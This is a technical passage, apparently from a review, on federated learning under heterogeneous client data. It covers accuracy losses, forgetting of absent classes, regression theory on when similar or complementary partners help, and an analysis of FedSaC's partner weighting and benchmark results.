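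Unequal amounts of data barely reduced FedAvg's accuracy, because it weights clients by size, but Li, Diao and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD and FedNova did much worse in this setting. Combining skews can lower accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 68.2% with label skew, 68.9% with noisy inputs and 66.1% with both. Li, Diao and colleagues left out concept shift, on the grounds that most federated learning assumes a common p(y|x), so their comparison doesn't cover hospitals that apply different diagnostic thresholds.

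### When ranking survives and detection fails

Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a logistic regression to detect anomalies in data from connected devices. Eight clients held traffic from industrial and other devices, and two held records from medical devices. The model trained on pooled data caught 99.3% of the anomalies in the test set, missing 101, and raised 484 false alarms. The FedAvg model caught only 53.0%, missing 7,246, and raised 14 false alarms, although both models had an AUC of 0.995.

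AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Detection also depends on a cut-off, here a probability of 0.5. Suppose a model gives three anomalies probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two normal cases 0.4 and 0.2. The AUC is 1, and all three anomalies are above the cut-off. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of every case lowers the probabilities to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.24 for the anomalies and 0.08 and 0.03 for the normal cases. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 1, but only one anomaly is now above the cut-off.

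Label skew can produce this kind of shift, because the same evidence points more strongly to a disease where the disease is common, as with the shadow on the tuberculosis X-rays. In the anomaly study, 95% of the medical test cases were anomalies, compared with 47% of the others. That difference is about 3 in log-odds, and a single model has only one intercept for all clients. As this would predict, the loss was concentrated in the medical data, where FedAvg caught only 29.0% of the anomalies, compared with 91.7% in the other clients' data. The intercept is probably not the whole explanation, since averaging also changed which features mattered. Average systolic blood pressure, for example, fell from 12th to 30th in importance for the medical anomalies.

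The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's scores into better probabilities without retraining it. Recall, the share of anomalies caught, rose to 99.9%. But balanced accuracy for the medical clients fell from 0.645 to 0.607. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of normal cases correctly cleared. Their recall was 0.990, so the model cleared only about 22% of normal medical cases. It flagged nearly every case, which is usually right when 95% of cases are anomalies. The AUC within the medical data was 0.940, also lower than the overall figure.

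The result also depends on when training stopped. The federated model's recall was 0.993 after four rounds, the same as with pooled data, but 0.373 after round 19 and 0.530 after round 20, the last. The dataset also raises doubts, because one table lists 113 cases for a client that has 3,049 test cases in another, and the inputs include the proportion of anomalous events in each case, which is close to the label the model has to predict. The study is good evidence that a high AUC can hide a failure to detect anomalies, but weaker evidence of how large that failure usually is.

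### Forgetting absent classes

The last layer of a classification network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with p_c the probability of class c. When a client trains on an image of class y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class c is p_c − 1 if c is y, and p_c otherwise. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others. A client with no tuberculosis images lowers the tuberculosis score at every step. *FedDistill* (2024) uses this derivative to explain why local models become biased against classes that are rare in their own data.

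Measurements inside the network fit this account. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* found that skew moved the first convolutional layer and the last layer furthest from the weights that training on pooled data gives. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) found that after local training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was high on data like the client's own but dropped sharply on the rest, where the averaged model also got worse. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) found nearly total forgetting of classes that a client lacked or had few examples of, while accuracy on the client's dominant classes improved.

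*Flashback* (2024) separates this local forgetting from a second loss, which happens when the server averages the models and the result is worse on a class than the local models were. Both can reduce what a complementary client contributes. In the chest X-ray example, the general hospitals have 60 times as many images as the clinic, so the clinic's change to any last-layer parameter would have to be 60 times as large as theirs to cancel a change in the opposite direction. With pooled data, a misclassified tuberculosis image keeps raising the tuberculosis score until the model gets it right. The clinic's local training stops raising the score once its copy of the model predicts tuberculosis for the clinic's images, which happens easily if few of them show anything else.

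Clients can still gain complementary knowledge from each other. *Federated Learning and catastrophic forgetting in pervasive computing* (2022) trained models to recognise human activities from sensor data. One client had never seen static activities such as sitting, but it recognised them with good accuracy because other clients had learned them. But that client's training damaged the shared model, which performed only about half as well on three other activities as a client model with general knowledge.

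Several remedies target forgetting. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) changes the local loss so that training ignores classes the client does not have, which removes the constant downward push on their scores. *FedDistill* uses the shared model as a teacher during local training. In *Non-IID Data Based Federated Learning Using Mutual Knowledge Distillation*, He and Peng train the local models on one another's outputs for artificial images before the server averages them. They warn that weighting every model equally can mislead the others, because some models are poor at some classes, so their method gives more weight to models that do well on the artificial images. If only one client's model has learned a class, the other models' predictions need not override it on that class.

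### What better aggregation recovers

Some losses depend largely on the training method. In Hsu and colleagues' most skewed setting, FedAvg lost 55.9 points, and server momentum recovered 46.8 of them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) reports gains over FedAvg of 18.66 and 28.75 points on two traffic-sign datasets at α = 0.1, with two of 20 clients training in each round. In *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025), FedAvg scored 28.88% on skewed data, while FedProx scored 58.46% or 71.88%, depending on the weight of its proximal term. SCAFFOLD scored 18.78%, despite having the better theory. In *FedP3E* (2025), clients share a summary of each class (a prototype) along with their models, and the method reaches 95.11% on malware detection even under severe skew.

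Each method's developers measured these gains against a FedAvg baseline they had set up themselves, and that baseline often performed very badly. Broader comparisons, including that of Jimenez and colleagues, find smaller gains. *Med-MMFL* (2026) tested six algorithms on medical data in 16 settings and found no consistent winner, though FedProx came first in seven, mostly with skewed clients. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026) found that every strategy it tried lost accuracy on skewed data. Jimenez and colleagues did not test server momentum, so some of the loss they measured may be recoverable.

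Other accuracy losses have so far proved hard to correct. Momentum still left accuracy 9.1 points below that of pooled training. With one class per client on CIFAR-10, the best of the four methods in Flower's re-run reached 12.71% accuracy. The balanced shared set helped far more there, but it changes the clients' data, not the aggregation.

### Limits of simulated partitions

Li, Diao and colleagues simulated their splits partly because real federated datasets do not let researchers vary the skew, and they acknowledge that simulated splits may miss the complexity of real differences between clients. The steepest accuracy losses also occur at degrees of skew that may be rare in practice, judging by the natural clients that Siomos and colleagues measured. Natural clients can still differ a good deal, and in more than one way at once. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*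 (2020) uses image datasets in which both the class mix and the amount of data vary between clients.

These experiments have a more basic limit as a guide to choosing partners. They compare skewed and random splits of the same images, so they measure how the arrangement of the data affects accuracy, not how much any one client's data contributes. Removing one client from a random ten-way split of CIFAR-10 removes about a tenth of the images of each class, which would lower accuracy only slightly. If each client instead holds a single class, removing one client removes that whole class, and the model will misclassify every test image of it.

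## Theory of the benefit: when a different client adds more than a similar one

In a small enough regression problem, we can calculate exactly what each client adds. An outcome y depends on two inputs,

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise,

and the noise has variance 1. Each record has either x = (1, 0), which is direction 1, or x = (0, 1), which is direction 2. Direction 1 could stand for a common type of patient and direction 2 for a rare one. The best estimate of θ₁ is the average outcome of the n₁ records in direction 1, and its variance is 1/n₁. If the model will meet both directions equally often, its expected squared error, on top of the noise that no model can predict, is

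½(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Client A has 100 records in direction 1 and 4 in direction 2, so its error when it trains alone is ½(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.130. Client B is similar and offers 100 more records in direction 1, which lowers the error to 0.1275. Client C is complementary and offers only 20 records, all in direction 2, which lowers the error to ½(1/100 + 1/24), or about 0.026.

C has a fifth as many records as B but removes about 40 times as much error. A's error would stay above 0.125 no matter how many records B supplied, while a single record from C would lower it to 0.105.

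### Diminishing returns to repeated data

Adding one record in a direction that already has n records reduces the variance by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.05 when n is 4 and about 0.0001 when n is 100. The same rule applies to C's kind of data. Once C has joined, a second client with 20 records in direction 2 would lower the error from 0.026 to 0.016, less than a tenth of the improvement C made.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives the general form of this calculation. It proves that, when clients share p(y|x) and the model can represent it, Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) determines how difficult learning is. Here I_S is the Fisher information of the training data, which measures how much an average record reveals about each parameter, and I_T is the same for the data the model will face. For A, I_S has 100/104 and 4/104 on its diagonal, and I_T has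 1/2 and 1/2. The trace is 13.52, and dividing it by A's 104 records gives 0.130 again. Some game-theoretic models of incentives also use Fisher information to measure how diverse a client's data are.

Repetition also wastes effort when clients choose which records to label. Mohr and Weinshall (2026), in *Coordination on a Budget*, divide the inputs into cells and count how many are covered, meaning that at least one client has labelled a record there. If a new client covers cell m with probability aₘ and the existing clients have already covered it with probability cₘ, the expected number of cells it duplicates is the sum of aₘcₘ over all cells. With three existing clients who each cover a cell half the time, cₘ is 0.875. A fourth client of the same kind is then the first to cover the cell only 6% of the time, compared with 50% for a cell no other client covers. The advantage of differing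 clients holds for small labelling budgets. With larger budgets, clients look for records on which their models have high uncertainty, and models trained on skewed data estimate that uncertainty poorly.

### What the model is for

The error of 0.026 assumes that the model meets both directions equally often. Other uses give other answers:

| Records pooled | Both directions equally | Direction 1 only | A's own mix (100 to 4) |
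|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.0192 |
| A and B | 0.1275 | 0.005 | 0.0144 |
| A and C | 0.0258 | 0.010 | 0.0112 |
| A, B and C | 0.0233 | 0.005 | 0.0064 |

If all of A's cases lie in direction 1, B halves A's error and C does nothing. C becomes the better partner once more than about 2.3% of A's cases lie in direction 2. In A's own records the share is 3.8%, so C is still the better partner on that mix, but by much less. Direction 2 is 25 times rarer than direction 1 in those records, and A's estimate of it is 25 times less precise, so each direction accounts for half of the error. C can therefore remove at most half of the error, however much data it supplies.

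A theorem on transfer learning, in which data from a source distribution help with a different target, leads to the same limit. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, distinguish weak from strong transfer. Under weak transfer, the best guaranteed rate is no better than that of an oracle that uses only the better dataset. Linear regression always falls under weak transfer, as does any problem with a convex loss and a convex set of models. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it permits the fall from 0.0192 to 0.0112 but rules out guaranteeing a much larger improvement on A's own distribution.

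Under strong transfer, training on both datasets can work far better than training on either alone. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example, a classifier could rely on the background colour of a photograph, which predicts the label in the source but not in the target. A few target records are enough to rule out that classifier, and the large source dataset can then identify a good one. The tuberculosis clinic might need the hospitals' data for this reason. If nearly all the clinic's X-rays show the disease, a model could learn to recognise the clinic's scanner instead, and the hospitals' few tuberculosis images would help to expose the mistake.

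For a fixed total number of records, the regression error is lowest when the number of records in each direction is proportional to the square root of how often that direction occurs. If common cases outnumber rare ones 25 to 1, the best pool has a ratio of 5 to 1, or 20 rare records for every 100 common ones. A has 4, so it gains more per record from C than from a client with its own mix. After C joins, the pool has 24 rare records, and another common record would then help slightly more than another rare one.

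A partner with a different p(x) can even be more useful than more of the target's own data. Suppose the label depends on whether a measurement exceeds some unknown cut-off, and the target's measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 records, the nearest ones on either side of the cut-off are about 0.02 apart. If a partner's 100 records all fall in a band a tenth as wide around the cut-off, the gap is about 0.002, the same as with 1,000 of the target's records. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) calls the strongest form of this effect "super-transfer" and measures relatedness with a transfer exponent ρ. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) converts ρ into an effective sample size, with n source records worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target records. For example, 10,000 source records are worth about 100 target records when ρ = 2, and more than 10,000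 when ρ is below 1.

The test data must also stay the same for every partner compared. If the test set had the same proportions as the pooled training data, the regression error would always be 2 divided by the total number of records. B would then look better than C, with an error of 0.0098 against 0.0161, because adding B makes the test set easier.

### Partners whose labels disagree

So far A and C have shared the same θ₂. Suppose C's true coefficient is θ₂ + δ instead, which is a simple case of concept shift. Pooling A's 4 records with C's 20 moves the estimate away from A's true value by 20δ/24 on average, and A's error on the equal mix becomes

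½(1/100 + 1/24 + (20δ/24)²).

The first two terms are variance, which falls as records accumulate, while the last is squared bias, which does not. When δ exceeds about 0.55, the total is above 0.130 and A would do better alone. This is called negative transfer.

Pooling hurts A in a given direction when δ² > 1/*a* + 1/*c*, where *a* and *c* are the numbers of records that A and its partner have in that direction. For C in direction 2, the threshold is δ² = 1/4 + 1/20 = 0.3, or δ ≈ 0.55. For B in direction 1, it is δ² = 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, or δ ≈ 0.14. C can therefore differ from A almost four times as much as B can before pooling hurts A, because A's own estimate in direction 2 is so poor.

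A cannot easily tell whether C would help or harm it. Even if the two clients' true values are identical, the difference between their estimates has variance 1/4 + 1/20 by chance. Disagreement starts to do harm at exactly one standard error of this difference, which is too small to detect reliably. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (2020) finds a related limit when a learner has to work out how to mix several sources. Its error bound contains a term of order √(d/m₀), where d is the complexity of the model and m₀ is the number of labelled target records. This term can make the bound no better than the one for training on the target data alone.

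A client that knew the typical size of δ could avoid harm by giving its partner less weight. The best weight for C's estimate of θ₂ is 0.25/(0.3 + δ²). At δ = 0.55 this is about 0.42 instead of 0.83, and A's error falls to 0.078, whereas plain pooling would only break even. More generally, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) prove in *Model-sharing Games* that, for mean estimation and linear regression, extra partners never raise a client's expected error if every client can choose its own weights for all the others' models.

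With one shared model, their result is quite different. If M clients have n records each, the expected error of the shared estimate of a mean is

μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M,

where μ is the average noise variance and σ² is the variance of the true means across clients. Joining pays only if n < μ/σ². With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, three clients with 5 records each lower their error from 2 to 1.3 by working together, but with 25 records each they raise it from 0.4 to 0.8. This model cannot show a benefit from complementary data, because its clients differ only in their true means, the amount of their noise and the size of their samples. Nobody holds records from a region that the others lack.

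Adding more data from a client that differs can turn a benefit into a loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, derived the error of pooled linear regression when the number of features grows along with the number of records. They simulated 100 features, 300 target records and noise variance ¼, with the two clients' coefficients about 1.4μ apart. Their formulas predict that source data always help when μ is below 0.25 and always hurt when it is above 0.43. In between, a limited amount helps. At μ = 0.35, the error is lowest with about 120 source records, and with more than about 320, pooling is worse than training on the target data alone. Using fewer source records when the coefficients are far apart achieves the best possible rate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Analysis of Information Transfer from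 Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on text classification and found that adding source data step by step until performance dropped cut computation by 65% without losing accuracy.

*Homophily Heterogeneity Matters in Graph Federated Learning* (Yu, 2025) calls two clients complementary whenever the similarity of their data is below 0.5, so C would count as complementary to A even if its labels contradicted A's.

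### When a shared p(y|x) is not enough

Yan and colleagues' rule, which their method FedSaC applies, is that partners should differ moderately in p(x) but agree on p(y|x). The regression supports this rule, but the model must also be able to represent the shared relation.

Suppose y = x² for two clients, one with inputs from 0 to 1 and the other with inputs from 1 to 2, and both fit a straight line. The best line has slope 1 for the first client and slope 3 for the second, each with a mean squared error of 0.0056. A single line for both has slope 2 and an error of 0.089, 16 times as large. Pooling harms both clients even though they have the same p(y|x), but the conflict would disappear if they fitted a quadratic curve. The paper on maximum likelihood also finds that reweighting the training data towards the target can beat ordinary maximum likelihood when the model is wrong.

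Pooling carries a different risk when models have more parameters than records. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) ran simulations that combined 25 target records with 75 from each of three sources, using models that fit their training data exactly. Pooling could beat the paper's own methods when the sources matched the target, but it failed catastrophically when the distributions differed. A more careful transfer method did better, but one source still caused negative transfer under added covariate shift.

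Yang and colleagues found a case in which covariate shift helps. When the partner has fewer records than the target, any shifted partner in the family they studied does at least as well as one with inputs distributed like the target's. When the partner has more records, the identical partner does better. They attribute the benefit to "complementary spectra", meaning that the partner's inputs vary most where the target's vary least. But their comparison fixes the product of the input variances, not the sum, so a shifted partner has more total variation. As a rough calculation with two directions, suppose the target has 300 records, the partner has 100, and the target's variances are both 1. Partner variances of 4 and ¼ give a total error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0050 for variances of 1 and 1. If the shifted partner's variances are instead 1.6 and 0.4, which have the same sum as 1 and 1,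 the error is 0.0051 and the advantage disappears, because the target's inputs already vary equally in both directions and the partner has no weak direction to compensate for.

### A bound that favours similar clients

General theory extends the trade-off between variance and bias to classifiers of any kind. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, bound the error of client i when it trains on a weighted mixture of all clients' data. With high probability,

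error ≤ (best possible error for i) + 2κ√(Σⱼ αⱼ²/mⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼ D(i, j).

Client j has mⱼ records and weight αⱼ, and κ grows with the complexity of the model. The middle term accounts for finite data. If the weights are proportional to the numbers of records, it equals 2κ/√m, where m is the total number of records, so every extra partner reduces it. The last term accounts for differences between clients. D(i, j) is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's error at client i and its error at client j.

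Bao and colleagues conclude that clients with more data should be more "picky". The largest D a client should accept is κ√m/(2mᵢ), which falls as its number of records, mᵢ, grows. The regression leads to the same conclusion, since 1/a + 1/c shrinks as a grows.

The distance D can be large even when clients differ only in p(x), which makes the bound a poor guide to complementary clients. In a classification version of the example, a model that is always right in direction 1 and always wrong in direction 2 errs on 3.8% of A's cases, none of B's and all of C's. D(A, B) is therefore 0.04 and D(A, C) is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although all three clients label every case the same way. By this bound, A should choose B, but C gave the lower regression error on A's own mix. A valid upper bound can rank partners wrongly because it allows for the worst model in the class, and A's own data would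 have ruled that model out.

### Noisy labels and very small samples

Noise in C's labels affects A differently from disagreement. Suppose C's labels are right on average but have noise variance s². If A pools C's 20 records with its own 4 at equal weight, the variance in direction 2 is (4 + 20s²)/24², which exceeds the 1/4 that A gets alone only when s² is above 7. With suitable weights, C's records never hurt, and 20 records with s² = 7 count as about 3 of A's own.

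With 20 records, noise and disagreement at these break-even points do the same damage, but adding records reduces the damage from noise and increases the damage from disagreement. With 200 records and s² = 7, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.034, even without reweighting. With 200 clean records and δ² = 0.3, the error in direction 2 rises to 0.29. More records can therefore make up for a complementary client's noisy labels, but not for a mistake it makes every time.

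Each record is most valuable when the sample is very small, provided other clients' data already constrain the model a little. If A had no records in direction 2 and predicted zero there, its error in that direction would be θ₂². One record from C would change that error to 1, the noise variance, which is an improvement only if θ₂² is greater than 1. With 20 records from C, the error would be 0.05, so C helps unless θ₂² is below 0.05.

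Averaging separately trained models makes small samples even riskier. For linear regression with D normally distributed features, Donahue and Kleinberg give the expected error of a model trained on n records as μD/(n − D − 1). With ten features, a client with 111 records has an error of 0.1μ, and one with 12 records has an error of 10μ. Including the smaller client's model in the average could therefore do harm, even though pooling its 12 records with the other client's data would not.

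### Averaging instead of pooling

Most of these calculations assume that the group trains as if it had pooled its records, as FedAvg does when each client takes one step per round. If every client trained to its own optimum in each round, FedAvg would weight the estimates of θ₂ by the clients' total records, giving A's estimate 104/124 of the weight even though it is based on only four records. A's error on the equal mix would be 0.094. C would still help A more than B would, but about two thirds of C's benefit would be lost.

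Drift does not always increase the error this much. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the error is 0.0265, close to the 0.0258 from pooling. A has so few records in direction 2 that its loss is nearly flat there, so its model barely moves while C's moves a long way. The difference in curvature that caused drift in the two-client problem here helps preserve the complementary client's contribution.

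Neural networks are harder to merge. C's local training leaves θ₁ unchanged because C's records contain no information about it, but a network's parameters affect its predictions on all inputs. Lucchetti and Völp (2026) note in *CovFedAvg* that clients who see different parts of a task can learn models that are equally good locally but incompatible elsewhere. Their method fits a common model that all clients can reach through paths of low loss. It recovered an absolute-value function from clients that each saw a complementary part of the inputs, but directly fine-tuning the shared model with the same amount of computation also recovered it. On gas-sensor data, FedAvg reached 88.88% balanced accuracy, their method 89.84% and the fine-tuning 91.65%. The extra optimisation after averaging seems to matter more than the low-loss paths.

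Clients may also complement each other by measuring different inputs. *Collaboratively Learning Linear Models with Structured Missing Data* (2023) studies sensors that each observe some of the features in one linear relation. In this setting, averaging coefficients can give wrong results even without drift. If a hospital does not record smoking, its model will attribute part of smoking's effect to correlated features such as age, so its age coefficient means something different from the one at a hospital that records smoking. The paper's algorithm needs only two exchanges between each sensor and the server, and their size depends on the number of features, not the number of records.

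### The conditions in one inequality

The regression allows a general comparison. Let q be the share of cases in direction 2 that the model will face, and a₁ and a₂ the records the group already has. A similar client offers b records in direction 1, and a complementary one offers c records in direction 2, with noise variance s² and disagreement δ. Under pooling, the complementary client adds more when

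q[1/a₂ − (a₂ + cs²)/(a₂ + c)² − (cδ/(a₂ + c))²] > (1 − q)[1/a₁ − 1/(a₁ + b)].

The left side is large when the rare cases come up often enough in the model's use (q), the group has few of them (a₂), and the newcomer's labels are reasonably clean and agree with the group's. The right side is small when the group already has many common cases. The inequality also assumes that the model can represent the shared relation and that the training method performs nearly as well as pooling the data.

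Suppose the three general hospitals have 10 tuberculosis images among their 30,000. A fourth general hospital would add 10,000 images, about 3 of them showing tuberculosis, while the clinic would add 500 that all do. If errors behaved as in the regression, the clinic would be the better partner whenever more than about one patient in 8,800 had tuberculosis. The rate in the hospitals' own data is one in 3,000, almost three times that threshold. A real image classifier does not follow this formula, so the threshold is only illustrative, but the gap leaves a lot of room for error. If the clinic defined the disease differently, the fourth hospital could easily be the better partner.

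### Value to one client and value to the group

A client can contribute much more or less to a partner than it receives in return. Suppose clients A, B and C each measure error only on the mix of cases in their own records. When all three pool their data and agree on the coefficients, A's error falls by two thirds, from 0.0192 to 0.0064, and B's halves, from 0.010 to 0.005. C reduces A's error more than B does, but C's own error falls by only a sixth, from 0.050 to 0.042, because the others add just four records in its direction.

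If B and C train a model without A, neither improves the other's predictions, because B needs only direction 1 and C only direction 2. For a new client that meets both directions equally often, however, their joint model has an error of 0.03, less than a quarter of A's error when A trains alone. Unless that client pays for the model, B and C have no reason to train it.

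## Experiments on choosing partners: similar, complementary or a mix

To apply the inequality above, a hospital would need to know how many records of each kind its possible partners hold, but those records stay private. Methods for choosing partners therefore use models, gradients or short data summaries that clients can send instead. Most of these methods match each client with the clients most similar to it.

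### The case for similar partners

Clustered federated learning divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group. CFL, from Sattler and colleagues, starts with a single group and splits it once the joint model stops improving, separating clients whose gradients point in different directions. IFCA, from Ghosh and colleagues, keeps several models on the server, and their number must be set in advance. In every round, each client tests all the models on its own data and joins the one with the lowest loss. PACFL, from Vahidian and colleagues, has each client send a few principal vectors, the directions in which its data vary most, and groups clients whose vectors lie at small angles to one another.

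Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *FedDAG*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. In one test, groups of clients received images of only two classes, in unequal amounts. In the other, the researchers changed the labels at some clients, so that an image of class 3 might carry the label 4 or 7 elsewhere. The accuracies in per cent were:

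| Method | Two classes per client | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.02 | 42.87 |
| CFL | 68.67 | 61.48 |
| IFCA | 86.64 | 64.58 |
| PACFL | 86.93 | 59.82 |
| FedDAG, grouping only | 88.67 | 67.79 |
| FedDAG, grouping and shared features | 90.76 | 69.90 |

Similar partners matter most when clients' labels conflict. PACFL did worst of the clustered methods in that setting, probably because it compares images and ignores their labels. FedDAG compares clients class by class, so it counts two clients as dissimilar if their images for the same class look different, even when their data as a whole look alike.

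Both tests suit clustering because the researchers built groups into the data, but real hospitals may not fall into groups. *Personalized Federated Learning with Inferred Collaboration Graphs* (Ye, Ni and colleagues, 2023) presents pFedGraph, a method that doesn't need them. The server mixes a separate model for each client, with more weight on clients that have more data and whose models resemble the client's own. The client then trains on its own records with that mixture as a guide. Ye and colleagues report that pFedGraph beat 14 other methods at various levels of skew, and also when some clients were malicious. Preferring similar models also helps defend against sabotage, because sabotaged models tend to look unlike those of honest clients.

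Newer methods also choose partners by similarity. *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs* (2025) divides clients into communities and lets only highly similar clients work together. *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (2025) builds the similarity of participants' models into a market for personalised models.

### Two clients with increasingly different data

Yan and colleagues tested the rule on two clients that cooperated by combining their model parameters. They gradually made the clients' data more different, and at each step recorded the similarity of the two models and the average accuracy after cooperation. Accuracy was highest when the data differed moderately, not when the models were most similar. Cooperation was less effective when the data were very different.

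This looks like the trade-off between variance and bias, but client drift could also explain it. Drift grows as clients' data diverge, so averaging could have harmed the models of very different clients even if pooling their records would have helped. Yan and colleagues recorded only the result of combining models, so their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. One pair of clients also does not show how much difference is "moderate" for other data.

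### How FedSaC weighs partners

Yan and colleagues used this result to design FedSaC, which, like pFedGraph, gives each client its own mixture of models. Each round works as follows.

1. Each client trains the mixture it received on its own data. An extra term in the loss rewards it for staying close to that mixture.
2. The client runs its records through the trained model and collects the values that the network computes just before its final layer, 84 per image. From this table of features it extracts the three main directions.
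3. It sends the server its model and the three directions.
4. For each pair of clients, the server calculates the similarity of their models, sᵢⱼ, and the overlap of their features, cᵢⱼ.
5. The server uses both numbers to choose the mixing weights and sends each client its new mixture.

The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two models, each treated as one long list of parameters. It stands in for similarity in p(y|x), on the assumption that a trained model captures how inputs relate to labels. The overlap cᵢⱼ stands in for similarity in p(x) and is computed from principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one client's subspace and any direction in the other's, and each later one is found the same way among the remaining directions. FedSaC takes the cosine of the average of the three angles, so cᵢⱼ is 1 for identical subspaces,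 where every angle is 0°, and 0 for perpendicular subspaces, where every angle is 90°.

The weights Wᵢⱼ for client i then minimise

Σⱼ [(Wᵢⱼ − pⱼ)² + α cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ − β sᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ],

where pⱼ is client j's share of all records. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The first term pulls them towards those of FedAvg.

The signs are easy to misread. Yan and colleagues call cᵢⱼ the "complementarity" metric, but it is largest when two clients' features coincide. Since the server minimises the sum, the plus sign makes overlap costly, and the term is really a penalty on redundancy. The minus sign in front of β does the opposite for similar models. As long as no weight reaches zero, the solution is

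Wᵢⱼ = pⱼ + ½(gᵢⱼ − ḡᵢ), where gᵢⱼ = β sᵢⱼ − α cᵢⱼ

and ḡᵢ is the average of gᵢⱼ over all clients, including client i itself.

In an example with three clients of equal size and the paper's usual settings, α = 0.9 and β = 1.4, client 1 has a similar partner (model similarity 0.9, average angle 20°) and a complementary partner (model similarity 0.8, average angle 70°). The formula gives client 1's own model a weight of 0.30, the similar partner 0.25 and the complementary partner 0.45. With α = 0, the weights would be 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26. If the complementary partner's labels conflicted with the others' and its model similarity dropped to 0.3, its weight at α = 0.9 would fall from 0.45 to 0.22.

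A client's own model overlaps completely with itself, so it receives the full overlap penalty. When Yan and colleagues used only the overlap term, clients almost entirely abandoned their own models, which hurt training. With only the similarity term, clients mostly kept their own models and learned little from the others.

Both stand-ins are imperfect. Label skew also changes a model's parameters, so two hospitals with the same diagnostic rules but different patients can have a low sᵢⱼ, and FedSaC would then treat a complementary client as one that disagrees. The angles partly measure how far apart the models are, even if the data are the same, because each client computes its features with its own model.

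### FedSaC's results

Yan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, among ten clients. They split the images at random, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 0.1, or so that each client had only two classes (20 for CIFAR-100). The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset and method | Random | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 | Few classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
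| CIFAR-10, training alone | 54.81 | 72.72 | 83.83 | 91.07 |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 67.12 | 63.61 | 62.92 | 66.19 |
| CIFAR-10, CFL | 60.55 | 73.81 | 83.84 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-10, pFedGraph | 67.37 | 75.22 | 84.28 | 92.74 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSaC | 70.89 | 80.46 | 93.14 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-100, training alone | 16.13 | 30.63 | 47.68 | 49.42 |
| CIFAR-100, pFedGraph | 31.16 | 38.71 | 51.63 | 56.79 |
| CIFAR-100, FedSaC | 34.84 | 41.80 | 56.27 | 57.48 |

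Training alone beat FedAvg by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. This result comes mostly from how the methods were scored, so it is weak evidence against cooperation between clients with very different data. Personalised methods are usually scored on each client's own distribution, and that test gets easier as skew increases, because a local model can favour its client's common classes. FedAvg's single model cannot do this for every client at once.

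On a balanced test of all ten classes, the ranking would reverse. A model trained alone on two classes gets every image of the other eight wrong, so its 91.07% would fall to about 18%, while FedAvg's 66.19% would stay roughly the same. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) likewise found that training alone beat even centralised training on pooled data when clients differed strongly. Centralised training has no client drift, so drift cannot be the whole reason. Training alone is therefore the baseline that a personalised method has to beat, and at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 similarity matching hardly did, with CFL gaining 0.01 points over it and pFedGraph 0.45. Pramanik and colleagues did not compare against training alone, so some of the large gains from clustering may reflect easier tests.

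FedSaC's lead over pFedGraph on CIFAR-10 was 8.9 points with strong Dirichlet skew but only 0.15 with two classes per client. The theory predicts this pattern. A Dirichlet split often leaves a client with only a few images of some classes that still appear in its test, so a partner with many images of those classes can help a lot. With two classes per client, a partner's data on the other eight doesn't help in the test. Yan and colleagues describe these clients as lacking complementarity.

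Some of the gain must come from something else, though, because FedSaC still beat pFedGraph by 3.5 points when the images were split at random and all ten clients had the same distribution. In that setting, the penalty on overlap may keep clients from relying too much on their own models, which would help with any partner.

FedSaC's results also depend on tuning. For the two-class split, Yan and colleagues used different settings, α = 0.5 and β = 1.6, which assumes knowing beforehand how complementary the clients are. In all the splits they set α to zero for the last 30% of rounds to help the models converge, so FedSaC then weighed clients by similarity and size alone. When they varied λ, the strength of the term that keeps local models close to the mixture, the best CIFAR-100 accuracies were 32.95% on the random split and 39.95% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, compared with 34.84% and 41.80%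 in the main results. This would cut the lead over pFedGraph by half or more. They varied α only from 0.6 to 1.2, so they didn't test FedSaC without the overlap term in that sweep.

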